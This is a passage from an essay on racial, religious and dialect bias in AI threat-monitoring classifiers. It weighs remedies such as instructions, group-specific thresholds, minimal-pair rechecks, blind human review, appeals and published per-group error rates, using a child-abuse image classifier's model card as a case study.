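The evidence on prompting is discouraging but indirect. The models in the police-dispatch audit reacted to cues despite an instruction to consider only the incident, though they might have reacted more without it. In the steering study, prompts reduced bias less than steering did on every measure. Adding a definition of hate speech that named sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly reduce missed hate against women.

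An instruction to ignore a trait can work only if the model recognises that trait. A model like OLMo 2, which reacted to dialect without inferring race, could not act on "Ignore the user's race". An instruction could also backfire, as drawing people's attention to race did in the weapon identification task. A prompt full of warnings about Muslims might affect a language model similarly, though that is speculation.

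Operators can test whether the instruction reduces bias in their own monitor by running the same minimal pairs with and without it. They should look at the gap within pairs rather than total false alarms, because a prompt that makes the monitor more reluctant to flag anything will reduce false alarms for every group, and the operator could mistake this for fairness.

### A different threshold for each group

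If mentioning a mosque raises every score by 0.4, raising the cut-off by 0.4 for messages that mention one restores both error rates exactly. No other remedy corrects a shifted criterion as precisely, and this one needs no retraining.

It can't repair weak sensitivity. To equalise both error rates in that case, the operator would have to make the monitor less accurate for the other groups, for example by deciding some of their cases at random. This satisfies equalized odds but doesn't help anyone in the badly served group.

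Using different thresholds for different groups may also be illegal, since anti-discrimination law often forbids treating individuals differently because of their group, even to produce more equal results. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That rule doesn't cover chatbots, but a company that needed less evidence to report white users than Black users could face a similar legal challenge. In the European Union, data protection law generally prohibits processing data that reveals race or religion unless an exception applies, so the company might not be allowed to sort its users into these groups at all.

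A higher cut-off for messages containing the word "mosque" is easier to defend than one for Muslim users, because it applies to anyone who writes the word and corrects a known error in the monitor. It is also harder to exploit. If a company demanded more evidence against users who say they are Muslim, someone planning an attack could claim to be Muslim to avoid being flagged. Adding "mosque" to a message wouldn't help them if the higher cut-off only cancels the effect of the word.

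### Second checks, blind review and appeals

Another check uses the minimal pair on live traffic. When the monitor flags a message that mentions a mosque, the operator reruns it with "gym" in place of "mosque". If the flag disappears, the word was decisive. The case then goes to a person for a final decision instead of triggering an automatic refusal or ban, because the mosque may be the target of a threat. In the earlier example, where the cue raises the false positive rate from 1% to 2.7%, this would pick out 63% of the false alarms about people who mention a mosque. The check adds little work because few messages are flagged. It doesn't catch threats that the monitor misses unless the operator also reruns the unflagged messages.

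A second, independent monitor or reviewer would also reduce false alarms, but its effect on the ratio between groups depends on whether it shares the first one's bias. Suppose it keeps 10% of the false alarms about other users. If it is unbiased, it also keeps 10% of those about people who mention a mosque, and the final false positive rates are 0.1% and 0.27%. If the cue shifts its judgement by the same 0.4, it keeps 19% of them, and the rates are 0.1% and 0.51%. Far fewer harmless people are flagged in both cases, but the ratio between the groups stays at 2.7 if the second check is unbiased and rises to about 5 if it is biased. Two models trained on similar text may well share a bias, so using a different company's model does not guarantee independence.

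Reviewers could work without seeing names, profile pictures or stated identities unless they ask for them. This loses little when the cue is a name, but when a group is the target, it has the same drawback as hiding cues from a monitor. A sensible procedure is for reviewers to record a first judgement without the cue, then see it and give a reason for any change. The reasons would show how often identity was useful evidence rather than just making the reviewer more nervous. Dialect is harder to hide, and reviewers may need help from a colleague who speaks it.

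Appeals correct mistakes only after the harm has begun. They are more useful for bans than for someone the police have already visited. Successful appeals also show where the monitor goes wrong, but only for people who appeal. If users in one group trust the process less and so appeal less often, fewer of their false alarms will be discovered, and the monitor will seem to treat them more fairly than it does.

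### Publishing error rates by group

Companies could publish the error rates that outsiders can't measure. In November 2026, OpenAI did so for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. Its model card, a document about the classifier's design and performance, has a section on how well the classifier works for different demographic groups (OpenAI, 2026). The classifier judges whether an image shows abuse, not whether a user is dangerous, so it isn't a threat monitor.

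*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged as other racial groups. The signal therefore missed 38.7% of the images in the first group and 9.7% to 15.5% in the others. This harms the children in the images tagged as Black, whose abuse is more likely to go unnoticed.

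The overall results did not show this gap. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. At fal, a company that tested it early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Based on those figures alone, the classifier looks like a clear improvement, and it may be one on average.

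The detection rates don't show what causes the gap between groups. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, abuse images tagged as Black score about 0.7 to 1 standard deviations lower, relative to the cut-off, than those of other groups. A lower cut-off would catch more of them, but the number of added false alarms depends on each group's false positive rate. The racial tags are estimates based on American categories, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that they don't measure physical appearance. The test images came from past cases and may differ from what people upload now. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better.

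Companies may fear that candid figures will bring criticism or lawsuits, and the first to publish looks worse than rivals that stay silent. But publishing may reduce bias. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research on other kinds of image recognition, where greater transparency reduced racial bias. Published figures also help the organisations that use a classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that a team that knows where its classifier fails can send that content to human reviewers.

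However, review has to be designed for the type of error it is meant to catch. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations get the classifier free only if they can review flagged content and report it. This review protects people from false alarms, but reviewers who see only flagged images will not find the ones the classifier missed. To narrow the gap in detection, an organisation would have to send reviewers images that score below the usual cut-off.

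For threat monitors, the most needed figure is the false positive rate by group. OpenAI's Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could give this rate separately for flags, bans and police referrals. The company could start with results on minimal pairs and error rates by language and dialect, since it can measure both without asking users for demographic information.
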